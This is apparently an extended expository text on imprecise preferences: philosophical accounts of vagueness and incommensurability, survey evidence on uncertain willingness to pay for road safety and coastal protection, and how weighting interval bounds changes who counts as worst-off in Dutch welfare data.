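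Broome's main argument against Raz's kind of incommensurability uses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. In wartime France, one of Sartre's students had to choose between staying with his mother, who needed him, and trying to reach Britain to join the Free French Forces. The safer the journey, the stronger the case for leaving, even if the student still cannot say which option is better. Vagueness can explain this, because a safer journey makes leaving better on more sharpenings, or ways of making "better than" precise. If the two options are definitely incommensurable, they remain so when the journey becomes slightly safer, and leaving seems no closer to being better.

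Broome does not regard this as conclusive. He also used to rely on a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He no longer claims the principle is always true, because of a counterexample from Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays but does not care how large they are. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, yet France is not definitely better than Ireland. The two kinds of indeterminacy may also coexist. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) shows how to add vagueness to a model that already allows several types of incommensurability.

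In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi traces the problem to conflicts among a person's values that are still unresolved when they have to decide. Chang points out that Levi does not rule out any of the three usual relations. Until the person resolves the conflict, they can treat either option as better, or the two as equal. Levi also used his theory to explain preference reversals. In 2002 the philosopher Erik Angner concluded that someone who follows the theory could make such reversals, but that Levi's account of what happens in the experiments fits the data poorly. People who hesitate between bets may still have unresolved conflicts, but the theory then needs another explanation for why their reversals run mostly in one direction.

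### Small improvements and ignorance

Philosophers often use the small-improvement test to argue that no exact comparison exists. For the two bets, the argument has two premises: neither bet is better than the other, and the P-bet plus ¥1 is not better than the $-bet. If the bets were equally good, the extra ¥1 would make the P-bet better, so they cannot be equally good either.

Someone who holds the ignorance view can reject both claims, because we have observed only that the person cannot tell which bet is better. For example, someone with an exponent of 0.9 values the P-bet at ¥16.15 and the $-bet at ¥17.14. Adding ¥1 raises the value of the P-bet to ¥17.26, which makes it the better bet. But if this person knows their values only to within a few yuan, they will be unsure both times and give the same answers as someone for whom no exact comparison exists.

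In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang compares a career in investment banking with one in interior design. She doubts that there is always a precise truth about whether an extra dollar of salary makes one career better than the other. Her argument only appeals to intuition, but it is more persuasive for careers than for small bets, because people at least know how to calculate a bet's average payoff.

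Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, argue from language that the comparison must have an answer. They defend the principle that if two things can be ranked on some quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. They think this holds for every comparative expression in natural language, including "better". If they are right, Raz and Chang are both wrong. But Broome's view is consistent with the principle, because on every sharpening of "better", one bet or the other is at least as good.

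Even if neither bet is better and the extra ¥1 does not change that, the bets may be incomparable, or we may be unable to rank them because words like "better" are vague. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument does not distinguish between these two views of indeterminacy. To tell them apart, we need evidence other than a failure to choose.

### What could separate the views?

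The views make different predictions about what happens when people learn more, choose repeatedly or look back on their choices:

| | Exact value, noisy access | "Better" is vague | Incommensurable or on a par |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information and careful thought | The range closes around the exact value | The range stays open | The range stays open |
| Choices as one option slowly improves | Shift gradually | Shift gradually | Need not shift within the range |
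| Two swaps that leave the person worse off | A particular swap was a mistake | At least one was a mistake, but perhaps neither definitely was | Perhaps neither was a mistake |

Khaw and colleagues accept that numerate adults can calculate an average payoff exactly if they take enough care. If doubt comes from noisy impressions of numbers, printing the average payoff next to each bet should shrink the range over which people are unsure. Any remaining doubt would have to come from something else, such as a person's attitude to risk. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, about as many people were in doubt when they were told the odds as when they were not, which is some evidence that missing information was not the main cause.

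Neither result would be decisive. A range that stays open would not refute every version of the ignorance view, because some philosophers believe that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can ever discover. If the range closes, the indeterminacy views could still be right, because people can resolve a conflict between their values or commit to one option. The experiment proposed in the last section would be more informative, because it would test whether the range closes around the same value whatever prices people have seen.

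With noise, the chance of choosing the P-bet falls gradually as the sure sum rises. Under Khaw and colleagues' formula, someone with σ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1 who is equally likely to choose the bet or a sure ¥16.15 would choose the bet about 94% of the time over ¥13, 70% over ¥15, 36% over ¥17 and 13% over ¥19. Someone who cannot rank the bet against any sum from ¥13 to ¥19, and tosses a fair coin in those cases, would choose it 50% of the time throughout that range, with an abrupt change to 100% for smaller sums and 0% for larger ones.

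The choices at Columbia shifted gradually, which counts against the idea that people simply toss a coin within a range that has sharp edges. But the choices of a person who uses whatever attitude to risk comes to mind will also shift gradually, even if none of those attitudes is their true one. How sharp the edges look also depends on how the experimenter records doubt. The Nottingham table produces sharp edges whether or not people feel them, while a cursor, like the one Butler and Loomes used in 1988, lets people show their confidence fading gradually.

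Enke and Graeber found that people who reported more uncertainty also gave more variable answers when they faced the same problem again. People therefore seem to anticipate their own inconsistency. The view that people have an exact value but don't know it easily explains this, but someone who knows they are picking arbitrarily from a range could also anticipate being inconsistent.

Asking people why they are unsure could be more useful. An experimenter could replace "not sure" with two answers, "one is better for me, but I don't know which" and "I have no more reason to choose one than the other". If people mostly chose the second even after seeing the average payoffs, that would support the indeterminacy views. But people may not be good judges of this, because failing to find a reason feels much the same as not having one.

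Chang also suggests checking whether an arbitrary decision settles the question. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, we can simply decide to call him bald, and nothing is left to find out. But suppose a teacher cannot say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful and arbitrarily declares that Timmy's is. Chang argues that the question remains open, so this is not a case of vagueness. Similarly, someone who writes down ¥13 because a form requires a figure may be just as unsure about the bet as before. This is a problem for Broome if borderline cases can always be settled by decree, but the question would also remain open if the person had an exact value and did not know it.

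**Regret.** Suppose someone swaps a 70% chance of ¥25 for the $-bet, and then swaps the $-bet for a 70% chance of ¥24. The first swap is a mistake for anyone with an exponent below about 0.885, and the second for anyone with an exponent above about 0.855, so at least one swap is a mistake whatever the person's exponent. Broome uses this kind of reasoning to argue that Sartre's student would definitely go wrong if he turned down a safe journey to stay with his mother and then left by a more dangerous route. There may be no answer, though, to which of his two choices was wrong.

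Chang disagrees. In her version, someone turns down a banking job to become a designer, then leaves design for the same banking job without its annual bonus. They end up worse off than they could have been, but she thinks they may have "nothing rationally to regret", because changing direction at some loss is a normal part of life. An experimenter could offer people the two swaps, then ask whether they had made a mistake and which swap they would undo. Asking before anyone plays a bet would keep disappointment at losing out of the answers. But Chang limits her argument to options that differ in kind, such as careers or works of art, and two ways of winning money may not differ enough for it to apply.

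### Whose decision is it?

If people have exact values that they fail to act on, someone else may be able to correct their mistakes. Khaw and colleagues think that people who turn down good small bets often fail to serve their own aims. Suppose someone takes ¥10 instead of the $-bet. If they want the highest average payoff and only noise makes them behave as if they had an exponent of ½, they give up ¥10 on average, and an adviser who tells them to take the bet is helping them. If the exponent of ½ reflects their real attitude to risk, the bet is worth only ¥5 to them, and following the same advice makes them ¥5 worse off. The adviser can't tell from the choice alone which case this is. The adviser could show the person the calculation and see whether they want to change their mind, though they may do so out of deference.

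If "better" is vague, neither option in a borderline case is definitely wrong, so an adviser has no definite error to correct in a single choice. Broome's argument still gives the adviser a reason to warn against a series of swaps that leads to something definitely worse. On Levi's view, an adviser can help someone think through a conflict between their values, but an answer that ignores one of those values does not resolve it.

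Chang gives the person the largest role. She thinks that when two options are on a par, people can commit to one and so create a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to the independence of a design career may make that career the better one for them. They can also "drift", choosing for reasons they already have without committing to anything. She argues that if one option were always at least as good as the other, people could only discover what they should do, never decide it. This explains why we might want some choices to be open, but it is weak evidence that they are. If Chang is right, an expert or a computer that chooses for someone may pick a reasonable option but cannot make the commitment for them.

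## How do surveys on public goods record uncertain values?

Governments often need a money value for things that nobody buys separately, such as cleaner water or safer roads. Contingent valuation is a survey method for finding out what such goods are worth to people. An interviewer describes a change and how people would pay for it, for example through higher taxes, then asks for the most they would pay or whether they would pay a particular sum.

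Small differences in people's answers can change an estimate by millions of pounds. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their risk of dying on the roads by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million for a change that prevents one death on average, so economists would value preventing a death at £2 million. If everyone were unsure whether they would pay sums between £10 and £40, the value could be anywhere from £1 million to £4 million.

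People have more reason to be unsure in these surveys than in experiments on bets. They have usually never bought the good, they have no market price to remember, and the quantities can be hard to grasp. In a national British survey in 1982, interviewers asked people whether they would rather reduce one risk of death from 2 to 1 in 100,000 or another from 20 to 15 in 100,000. The second reduction is five times as large, but 47% of people chose the first. When interviewers went back to some people about a month later, many gave very different sums of money from before.

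Public goods are therefore a second, harder test of the containment claim. If ranges are wider for unfamiliar goods, they can contain conflicting answers that are further apart.

### Buying and selling safety

Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994), in *Imprecise Preferences and the WTP-WTA Disparity*, asked what people would pay for a lower risk of nonfatal road injuries and what they would accept for a higher one. In Bayrak's description of the procedure, the interviewer had a numbered disc with a window that showed one sum at a time. For each sum, people said whether they were definitely willing to pay it, definitely not willing, or not sure. The interviewer turned the disc to a higher sum after a "willing" and to a lower one after a "not willing", stopping after finding the highest sum the person was sure they would pay and the lowest sum they were sure they would not. If the two sums were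 different, the interviewer also asked for a best estimate.

For a small change in risk, standard theory allows only a small gap between buying and selling values. Imprecision could explain a larger gap if people buy near the bottom of their range and sell near the top. Dubourg and colleagues found that people's preferences were significantly imprecise, but this explained only part of the gap. The least people would accept for an increase in risk was often more than the most they would pay for an equal reduction. Bayrak describes a similar 1998 result by the economist Gwendolyn Morrison, in which the bottom of the selling range was significantly higher than the top of the buying range.

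We could still define the range of imprecision as the whole gap between buying and selling values, but then the gap couldn't test the containment claim, because neither value could fall outside the range. *On the interpretation of the WTP/WTA gap as imprecise utility* gives axioms for this interpretation, under which a person prefers one good to another exactly when they would pay more for the first than they would accept for the second. These preferences form an interval order in which each good's interval runs from its buying value to its selling value.

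A better defence is that people were describing what they would do, which may not show what they prefer. Suppose someone is unsure about every sum from £30 to £200 and keeps the status quo when unsure. They would refuse to pay £70 for a safer car and also refuse to accept £70 for an equally large increase in risk. They might call both refusals definite, because they know they would not trade. An interviewer could check this by offering a choice between the safety improvement and £70 as a gift, so that neither option is the status quo. If the person is unsure which to take, £70 is within their range of uncertainty.

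The usual rival explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. But Chapman and colleagues (2023) found that the gap was at most weakly correlated with measures of loss aversion. The gap also varies greatly between people. In a British study of road injuries by Carthy and colleagues (1999), about a fifth of people wanted at least ten times as much money to put up with an injury as they would pay for a quick cure. Another 18% wanted less than they would pay, which a rule of buying low and selling high within one range can't explain.

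### Two methods with separate ranges

Interviewers also recorded ranges in a 1991 national survey of British drivers and passengers, described in *The Value of Road Safety* (O'Reilly, Hopkin and colleagues, 1992). The survey divided people at random into two groups. In one, 414 people said what they would pay each year for a car safety feature that lowered their own risk of a particular injury. They gave the largest sum they were sure they would pay, the smallest they were sure they would not, and a best estimate.

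The 409 people in the other group imagined that they already had the injury and could choose a treatment that would either cure them or, if it failed, lead to a worse outcome, such as death. They stated the highest risk of failure they would accept, again as a range and a best estimate.

Both methods give the value of avoiding an injury as a fraction of the value of avoiding a death, which the government then put at £620,000. For an average serious injury, the results were:

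| | Bottom of range | Best estimate | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a safety feature | £211,000 | £273,000 | £391,000 |
| Accepting a risky treatment | £62,000 | £74,500 | £93,000 |

The range for people who were paying for safety was wide, with a top almost twice the bottom, yet the two ranges do not come close to overlapping. The same is true for each of the four injuries the survey valued separately. These are averages for different people, so they cannot show whether any one person's answers fell outside their own range. But because people were assigned at random, such a large difference almost certainly comes from the questions.

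O'Reilly and colleagues mainly blame the payment questions, because people took too little account of how much their risk would fall. Two of the questions described a safety feature that lowered the risk of the same injury, which left some lasting pain and restrictions. The feature lowered the risk by 12 in 100,000 in one question and by 4 in 100,000 in the other, so the larger reduction should have been worth about three times as much. Morrison (2000), in *Embedding and Substitution in Willingness to Pay*, found that people would pay only 20% more for the larger reduction on average. Of the 395 people who answered both questions, 178 gave the same sum twice and 37 offered more for the smaller reduction.

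Uncertainty could explain some of these answers. If someone's range was £10 to £30 for the small reduction and £30 to £90 for the large one, they could say £30 both times. But both ends of their range would still be three times as high for the large reduction. In the survey, both ends rose by only about a quarter. The answers people were sure about were therefore almost as insensitive to the size of the reduction as their best estimates. This is a more serious problem for the imprecision view than scattered answers within a range, because the answers people are sure about should be the stable ones.

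Some economists think that people pay for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, whatever its size. Morrison points out that this cannot explain the road safety answers, because the feature protected only the person who bought it. Morrison suggests instead that each payment has two parts, one for what all similar goods have in common and one for the particular good. O'Reilly and colleagues report that some people seemed to have a "personal safety expenditure budget" and gave that amount as their answer for every improvement. Someone with a £30 budget may be quite sure of that figure, but as the amount they should spend on safety in general rather than the value of a particular improvement.

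Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1997), in *Imprecise Preferences and Survey Design in Contingent Valuation*, found the same problems in another study of road safety. People's values were imprecise, subject to several systematic biases, and insensitive to the amount and type of safety they were buying. The 1991 survey suggests that asking people for a range would not remove this insensitivity, so careless choice from a wide range is probably not its only cause.

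### Ways to record doubt

Many surveys ask only whether a person would pay one particular sum, and vary the sum between people. This yes-or-no format resembles a vote on a tax, and its supporters argue that it gives people little reason to answer dishonestly. But a hesitant yes looks the same as a confident one. Researchers have tried several ways to tell them apart:

| Format | What people answer | What the analyst has to decide |
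|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, then a certainty score | "Yes", then "70% sure" | How certain a yes has to be |
| Yes or no, then a graded answer | "Yes", then "probably would pay" | Which grades count as a yes |
| Graded answers at many prices | "Definitely" at £10, "not sure" at £30 | Where a yes ends |
| Interval of their own choice | "Between £20 and £40" | Which point, if any, to use |

**Certainty scores.** Chuan-Zhong Li and Leif Mattsson (1995) asked people whether they would pay a given price and how confident they were in their answer, as a percentage. They treated the percentage as the chance that the answer matched the person's true value, so a yes with 70% confidence meant a 70% chance that the value was above the price. This assumes that the person has an exact value but is unsure what it is. Patricia Champ and colleagues (1997) instead used a ten-point scale, which lets an analyst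 count only the most certain yeses.

Richard Ready, Ståle Navrud and Richard Dubourg (2001) followed the yes-or-no question about one price with a choice of graded verbal answers, such as "definitely", "probably" and "not sure". Words may be easier to use than percentages, but two people can mean different things by "probably".

**Graded answers at many prices.** Michael Welsh and Gregory Poe (1998) asked people to give a graded answer for each price on a list. Like the Nottingham table, this method shows where a person's doubt begins and ends. But people see the whole list, which may influence where they place those limits.

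**Self-chosen intervals.** Cecilia Håkansson (2008) let people answer with either one sum or an interval. Yuri Belyaev and Bengt Kriström developed statistical methods for such answers, and Prasenjit Banerjee and Jason Shogren (2014) studied intervals in auctions. People name their own figures, so the survey doesn't have to suggest any. However, they may choose round figures, such as £20 and £50, that only roughly match the range over which they are unsure.

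In all these formats, people can express doubt without penalty. Someone who ticks "probably would pay" for every price from £20 to £60 avoids both refusing to support a good cause and committing to pay for it. Critics therefore worry that these formats invite vague answers. The buyer-seller mechanism of Bayrak and Kriström penalises people for stating too wide a range, but it requires real trades, and surveys usually can't sell public goods such as a cleaner river.

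### How much can recoding change the result?

Before calculating an average value, analysts often turn each "unsure" into a yes or a no. Suppose a survey asks three groups of 100 people about prices of £10, £30 and £60:

| | £10 | £30 | £60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure they would pay | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Unsure | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Sure they would not pay | 30 | 50 | 80 |

A cautious way to estimate the average is to assume that everyone would pay exactly the highest of these prices they accept. If "unsure" counts as no, 50% of people would pay the first £10, 20% would pay another £20 on top of that, and 5% would pay another £30:

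0.50 × £10 + 0.20 × £20 + 0.05 × £30 = £10.50

If "unsure" counts as yes, the shares are 70%, 50% and 20%, and the average is £23. If the analyst leaves out unsure respondents, the average is about £13.70. With the same answers, a project that costs £15 per person would therefore pass under one rule and fail under the other two. An analyst who leaves out unsure respondents assumes that they would divide between yes and no in the same way as everyone else.

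In *Preference uncertainty as an explanation of anomalies in contingent valuation*, Smith, Day and Bateman (2019) recoded answers from a real survey. In summer 2004, interviewers in the English seaside town of Southwold asked people about extending the beach with more groynes (barriers that trap sand), funded by higher taxes. Most people knew the beaches well, and had visited them about five times a year on average.

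Smith and colleagues had usable answers from 916 people. In response to an open question, 272 of them stated the most they would pay. The others answered yes or no to a single price, with each price shown to 85 to 95 people. Everyone then said how sure they were, from "definitely would pay" to "definitely would not pay". Finally, they gave graded answers on a card that listed every whole number of pounds from £1 to £500.

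The table shows the share of people willing to pay each price, first as they answered and then counting only what they definitely would pay. The last row applies the cautious estimate from the example above:

| Price | Yes or no, all yeses | Open question, stated value | Yes or no, definite only | Open question, definite only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 63.7% | 39.0% | 39.6% | 36.4% |
| £30 | 33.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% | 8.5% |
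| £60 | 19.4% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| £100 | 12.6% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| £150 | 11.7% | 0.7% | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Average value | £28 | £8 | £13 | £7 |

Recoding cuts the average from the yes-or-no question by more than half but barely changes the average from the open question, so the gap between them shrinks from about £20 to £6. We would expect this if people often accept a price in their range when offered it, but state a sum from the bottom of the range when they must name one. Doubt therefore explains much of the gap, though not all of it. The remaining difference is statistically significant only at £150, but the groups were too small to detect modest differences at the other prices.

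Smith and colleagues are more sceptical of this explanation, partly because of how the least certain people answered. In the 2001 study by Ready and colleagues, nine of the 11 people who were "not sure" had said yes to the price. In Southwold, only 12% of 25 such people had, so almost all the hesitant yeses there must have come from people who said they "probably" would pay. Their yes was not an arbitrary pick, because they leaned towards paying. Recoding "probably" as no discards that information, while recoding only "not sure" as no hardly changes the result.

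### When the first price moves the range

As in the anchoring experiments, the first price in a survey often affects later answers. Smith and colleagues describe how this could happen to a person with a stable range. Suppose someone is sure they would pay £20 and sure they would not pay £40. If the survey starts at £10, they confidently say yes. When asked about £30, they are less sure they would pay, and they say no to show this. If the survey starts at £60, they confidently say no, then say yes to £30 because paying has become a possibility. Their answers would imply a value between £10 and £30 in the first survey and between £30 and £60 in the second, even though their range has not changed.

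This explanation predicts that people will report the same range whatever price they saw first, but in Southwold they did not. Among people who would pay something, those who had first considered £5 were sure they would pay £9.80 on average, compared with £45.40 for those who had first considered £150. This difference of nearly £36 is much larger than the £21 average width of the range in the £30 group.

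Part of the shift may come from who was included in the averages. In the £5 group, 65% of people would pay something, compared with about half of the £150 group, so the £5 group's average may have included more people with low values. But if we count everyone else as willing to pay nothing, the two averages are still about £6 and £23.

Ranges were also wider when the first price was higher, mostly because people who were sure they would pay more also had wider ranges. After allowing for this, only the £100 group had significantly wider ranges than the £5 group.

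Whether the price was a round number also affected people's answers. At £30, 34% of people said yes, compared with 50% at £28.70 or £31.30. Smith and colleagues had suspected that people treat a round price as negotiable and refuse it when they are unsure. The average range was similar at all three prices. But among people who would pay something, 56% of those who saw £28.70 put the bottom of their range close to that price, compared with 21% of those who saw £30. Many people seem to have taken the unusual figure as the point above which they were no longer certain.

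A flaw in the procedure could have produced some of these results. Before handing over the card, the interviewer marked on it the person's answer to the first price and asked about the next price up. Someone who had said they would definitely pay £28.70 therefore started from almost exactly that price when looking for the most they were sure they would pay. Measuring the range on another day or with a blank card would have been a fairer test.

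Still, if a mark on a card can move the ends of the range this far, the procedure influences the ends too. The containment claim fails here in a more basic way than it did in China, where many values for the $-bet fell outside the range. In Southwold, the range itself moved with the first price, as did the sums that people said they would definitely pay. The good was also fairly familiar, so there is little reason to expect more stable ranges for goods that people know less well. Researchers have paid less attention to this problem in health surveys, where Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay for Health*, examine how it affects stated values.

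However, people were not just giving vague answers. Those who considered very low or very high prices were surer of their answers than those who considered prices in between, as we would expect if people have a range of values for the good. The open question gave people no price to copy, and the ranges they reported afterwards were not excessively wide.

### Do people pay what they say they would?

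An analyst can choose between recoding rules by checking which one best predicts real payments. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* compares what people said they would pay with what the same people did when they had to pay. Everyone who had said no refused to pay, but some who had said yes did not pay either. Taking people's certainty into account, whether they stated it in words or numbers, made the gap much smaller. Champ and colleagues found in 1997 that donations matched the survey's prediction when they counted only people who were very certain of their yes.

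These results support treating a doubtful yes as a no when the aim is to predict who will pay. They don't show that an unsure person values the good at less than its price. People who keep their money whenever they are in doubt will refuse every price in their range, including prices at which buying might leave them better off. The cutoff can also differ between surveys, since one person may answer "eight out of ten" when another who is equally sure answers "definitely". Smith and colleagues advise caution about any such recoding before important policy decisions, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure doubt and their results conflict.

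Official advice has tended to assume that people's values are more exact than this. In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow wrote guidelines on contingent valuation for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Four years later, Dubourg and colleagues argued that the guidelines might rely far too heavily on people having precise preferences that respond to the size of the good. The OECD's review of the field refers readers to newer guidance, published in 2017 by Robert Johnston and colleagues. Smith and colleagues think their findings conflict with that guidance too, because a trivial price change had such a large effect on yes-or-no answers.

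They suggest that economists reconsider the open question, which many had abandoned because people may understate their values to avoid paying. In Southwold, 47% of people who answered the open question would pay nothing, compared with 48% of those who answered yes or no, so there was no sign that it led more people to claim a value of zero. People may still have understated values above zero, and sums from the bottom of a person's range will underestimate its middle. A survey could reduce this problem by asking for both ends of the range without suggesting a price. It could also show some people a random price first, to find out how far this moves the ends.

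## What if a decision needs a single figure?

A government that wants to give priority to its worst-off citizens has to identify them. If people are unsure what their own lives are worth to them, each person's value is a range, and these ranges will often overlap. To rank everyone, someone has to reduce each range to a single figure, and the choice of figure can determine who gets help. Analysts evaluating projects do much the same when they recode "unsure" survey answers as yes or no.

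Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, measured how much this choice matters in the Netherlands. They argue that there is no neutral way to make it.

### Putting a whole life on a money scale

Two people with the same income can differ greatly in their health and friendships. Economists can account for this with equivalent income, the income that, with perfect health and social relations, would be exactly as good for a person as their present life. Someone with €2,000 a month and a bad back might consider €1,500 in perfect health just as good, so their equivalent income is €1,500. Another person with the same income and back problem might say €1,000, because health matters more to them.

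For someone with imprecise preferences, equivalent income is an interval. The lower bound is the highest income at which they are sure they prefer their own life. The upper bound is the lowest income at which they are sure they prefer the healthy alternative.

In February 2022, Burone and Decancq looked for these bounds among members of a Dutch online panel, recruited through a random draw of households from the population register. Respondents compared their own life with an imaginary one that had perfect scores for health and social relations but less money. The first alternative offered half their income. If they preferred it, the next offered less, and if they preferred their own life, the next offered more. Each answer halved the interval. The questions stopped after ten rounds, or as soon as someone answered "I don't know".

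Of the 2,050 adults in the final sample, 26% answered "I don't know", meaning that they could not rank their own life against an alternative. They took longer to give this answer than to make a choice. People in worse health gave it more often, perhaps because perfect health was further from the life they knew. People who found the questions unclear also gave it more often, which suggests that some of the doubt was about the task. Most people who never said "I don't know" ended with an interval only a few euros wide, while the widest intervals were over €2,300.

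### Four conditions and one free number

Burone and Decancq set four conditions for turning an interval into a single figure:

1. Two people with the same interval are equally well off.
2. If both of one person's bounds are at least as high as another's, the first person is at least as well off.
3. If one person has the higher upper bound and the other has the higher lower bound, the two differences can cancel out. They do so when α times the difference in upper bounds equals 1 − α times the difference in lower bounds, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1.
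4. If a person has an exact equivalent income, that is their level of well-being.

They prove that only one formula meets all four conditions:

well-being = (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound

This is Hurwicz's fixed-weight rule for choosing between bets, except that α is now the weight on the upper end of the range instead of the lower.

The formula depends mainly on the third condition, which already assumes a constant rate of exchange between the two bounds. Without it, a planner could multiply the bounds and take the square root, which also meets the other three conditions. An interval of €400 to €900 would then count as €600, whereas the formula with equal weights gives €650. Burone and Decancq chose a constant rate because it is simple and makes the value judgement easy to see. Even someone who accepts all four conditions still has to choose α without guidance from them.

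### Two people whose order flips

Suppose only one of two people, Anna and Ben, can have a place on a support programme. Anna has €2,400 a month and a chronic illness. She would rather have perfect health and social relations with €1,200 a month than her own life, but answers "I don't know" when the amount is €600. Her equivalent income is therefore between €0 and €1,200. Ben has €800 a month and answers every question, which puts his equivalent income at €450, to within a euro.

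| Weight on the upper bound (α) | Anna | Ben | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | €450 | Anna |
| 0.25 | €300 | €450 | Anna |
| 0.375 | €450 | €450 | Neither |
| 0.5 | €600 | €450 | Ben |
| 1 | €1,200 | €450 | Ben |

A planner who chooses a low α helps Anna because she might be very badly off. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution*, defend a version of this as a "safety principle". If comparing lower bounds leads the planner to pass over Ben by mistake, he is at least not as badly off as Anna could have been after the opposite mistake. A planner who chooses a high α helps Ben because his well-being is certainly low, and accepts the risk that Anna's is lower.

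### Who counts as worst-off in the Netherlands?

The choice of α made a large difference to which Dutch respondents were in the worst-off tenth:

| Worst-off tenth | Lower bound (α = 0) | Midpoint (α = 0.5) | Upper bound (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |
| Average health score (out of 100) | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Unemployed | 3.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Answered "I don't know" | 65% | 32% | 20% |

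Of the people in the worst-off tenth under the lower bound, only 42% stayed in it under the upper bound, and 11% moved to the best-off tenth. The group's average income under the lower bound was not far below the sample average of about €1,800. Many people were in it mainly because their intervals were wide. A rule that seems to protect the poor can therefore leave out people whose lives are clearly going badly. If governments used this rule, people would also have a reason to say "I don't know" when they did know.

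Measured inequality changed too. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 100 when one person has everything, was 39.8 with the lower bound and 34.6 with the upper. For income alone it was 29.3.

At α = 0.75, unsure people made up 26.5% of the worst-off tenth, almost exactly their share of the whole sample. This apparent neutrality doesn't show that 0.75 is the right α, because people in poor health were more often unsure, and a correct ranking might well place more unsure people at the bottom.

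The way the questions stopped probably exaggerates all these differences. Anna's lower bound is zero only because nobody asked her about €300 or €100. If she is sure that she prefers her own life to perfect health on €300, her interval is €300 to €1,200, and she becomes better off than Ben once α passes 0.17 instead of 0.375. About one in twenty respondents answered "I don't know" in the very first round, which gave them an interval from zero, where their lives count as worth nothing, to their full income, where their health problems don't count at all. Burone and Decancq call the intervals conservative because they contain each person's true range, but intervals that are too wide make α look more important than it is. A table like the one used in Nottingham would give a fairer test because it finds both ends of the range.

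The bounds also depend on the method. Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting preferences for well-being measurement*, tried four methods with almost 2,000 people in France and found that the methods produced largely different values. If a different method moves both of Anna's bounds, choosing α carefully will not correct for the shift.

### Leaving some people unranked

A planner who does not want to choose α can rank only people whose order is the same for every α. Under the strictest criterion, one person is better off than another only if their whole interval lies above the other's. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert derive this non-overlap criterion from the principles that each person's own preferences should be respected and that, among people in perfect health, those with more money are better off. Decancq and Nys (2018), in *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, had likewise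 proposed a robust criterion that leaves some people unranked.

The dominance criterion is less strict. One person is better off if both of their bounds are at least as high as the other's and at least one is higher. Someone with an interval of €500 to €1,000 is better off than someone with €400 to €900, although the intervals overlap. The first person ranks higher at every α, provided the planner uses the same α for both.

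| Rule | Worse off, Anna or Ben? | Dutch pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals must not overlap | No answer | About 88% |
| Both bounds must agree | No answer | About 89% |
| Lower bound only | Anna | All |
| Midpoint | Ben | All |

The dominance criterion ranks hardly any more pairs than the non-overlap criterion. Neither can rank a pair when one interval lies inside the other, as Ben's lies inside Anna's. Most overlapping pairs were like this because most respondents had very narrow intervals.

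Leaving 11% or 12% of pairs open matters more when a programme has a fixed number of places. Burone and Decancq suggest giving priority to people who are among the worst-off at both bounds. In their sample, that would fill about 87 of the 205 places for the worst-off tenth and leave 118 undecided. They also suggest a compromise in which the planner requires agreement only across a narrower range of weights, such as 0.25 to 0.5. This would settle more cases, but not Anna and Ben's, because their order flips at 0.375.

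### Counting only choices that hold under every framing

These criteria start from what people say they are unsure about, whereas Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from what people choose. They treat one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. A framing here is anything that can affect a choice but should not matter to a planner, such as a default option or an arbitrary number the person has just seen.

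The rule can handle circular choices. Suppose someone picks a P-bet over a $-bet, the $-bet over ¥16, and ¥16 over the P-bet, but picks the P-bet when all three are on offer. Because they chose the P-bet when they could have had ¥16, the planner no longer treats ¥16 as better than the P-bet. The other two comparisons still hold, but they don't form a circle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule removes all such circles if the planner knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options. They also show that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices leaves at least as many comparisons undecided.

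For projects, the rule gives two figures instead of one. Suppose a council wants to close a footpath. A resident would accept the closure for £20 after seeing a low number but would want £50 after seeing a high one. They always choose the closure if offered more than £50 and never if offered less than £20. For sums in between, the rule gives no answer. If 1,000 residents feel this way and the closure is worth £40,000 to everyone else, the council cannot tell whether that gain would cover the compensation, which could be anything from £20,000 to £50,000.

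A single odd choice is enough to leave a comparison unresolved, so the more framings a researcher tries, the fewer comparisons can be settled. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out choices that people make when they misperceive their options, as when an American in London looks the wrong way before stepping into the road. An anchored price is harder to exclude on these grounds, because the person may fully understand what is on offer. The planner then has to decide which framings count, which is a value judgement much like choosing α.

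Mandler (2014) shows in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* that the rule can give very little guidance for a whole society. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. If people's preferences differ even slightly between framings, every way of dividing up goods can be Pareto optimal under such a rule. A planner would then have no reason to correct a small distortion, such as a little pollution, because the people affected would not prefer the correction under every framing.

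*Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) fills these gaps by having the planner weight each framing by how likely it is to reveal what a person really prefers. If the council gives the two framings equal weight, it will value each resident's loss at £35 and close the path. If it cannot settle on weights and judges the closure by the worst case, it will use £50 and keep the path open. This approach assumes that one of the framings reveals a true preference. If no exact value exists, the weights cannot be probabilities of finding it, and they become a value judgement like α.

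### When a partial ranking is enough

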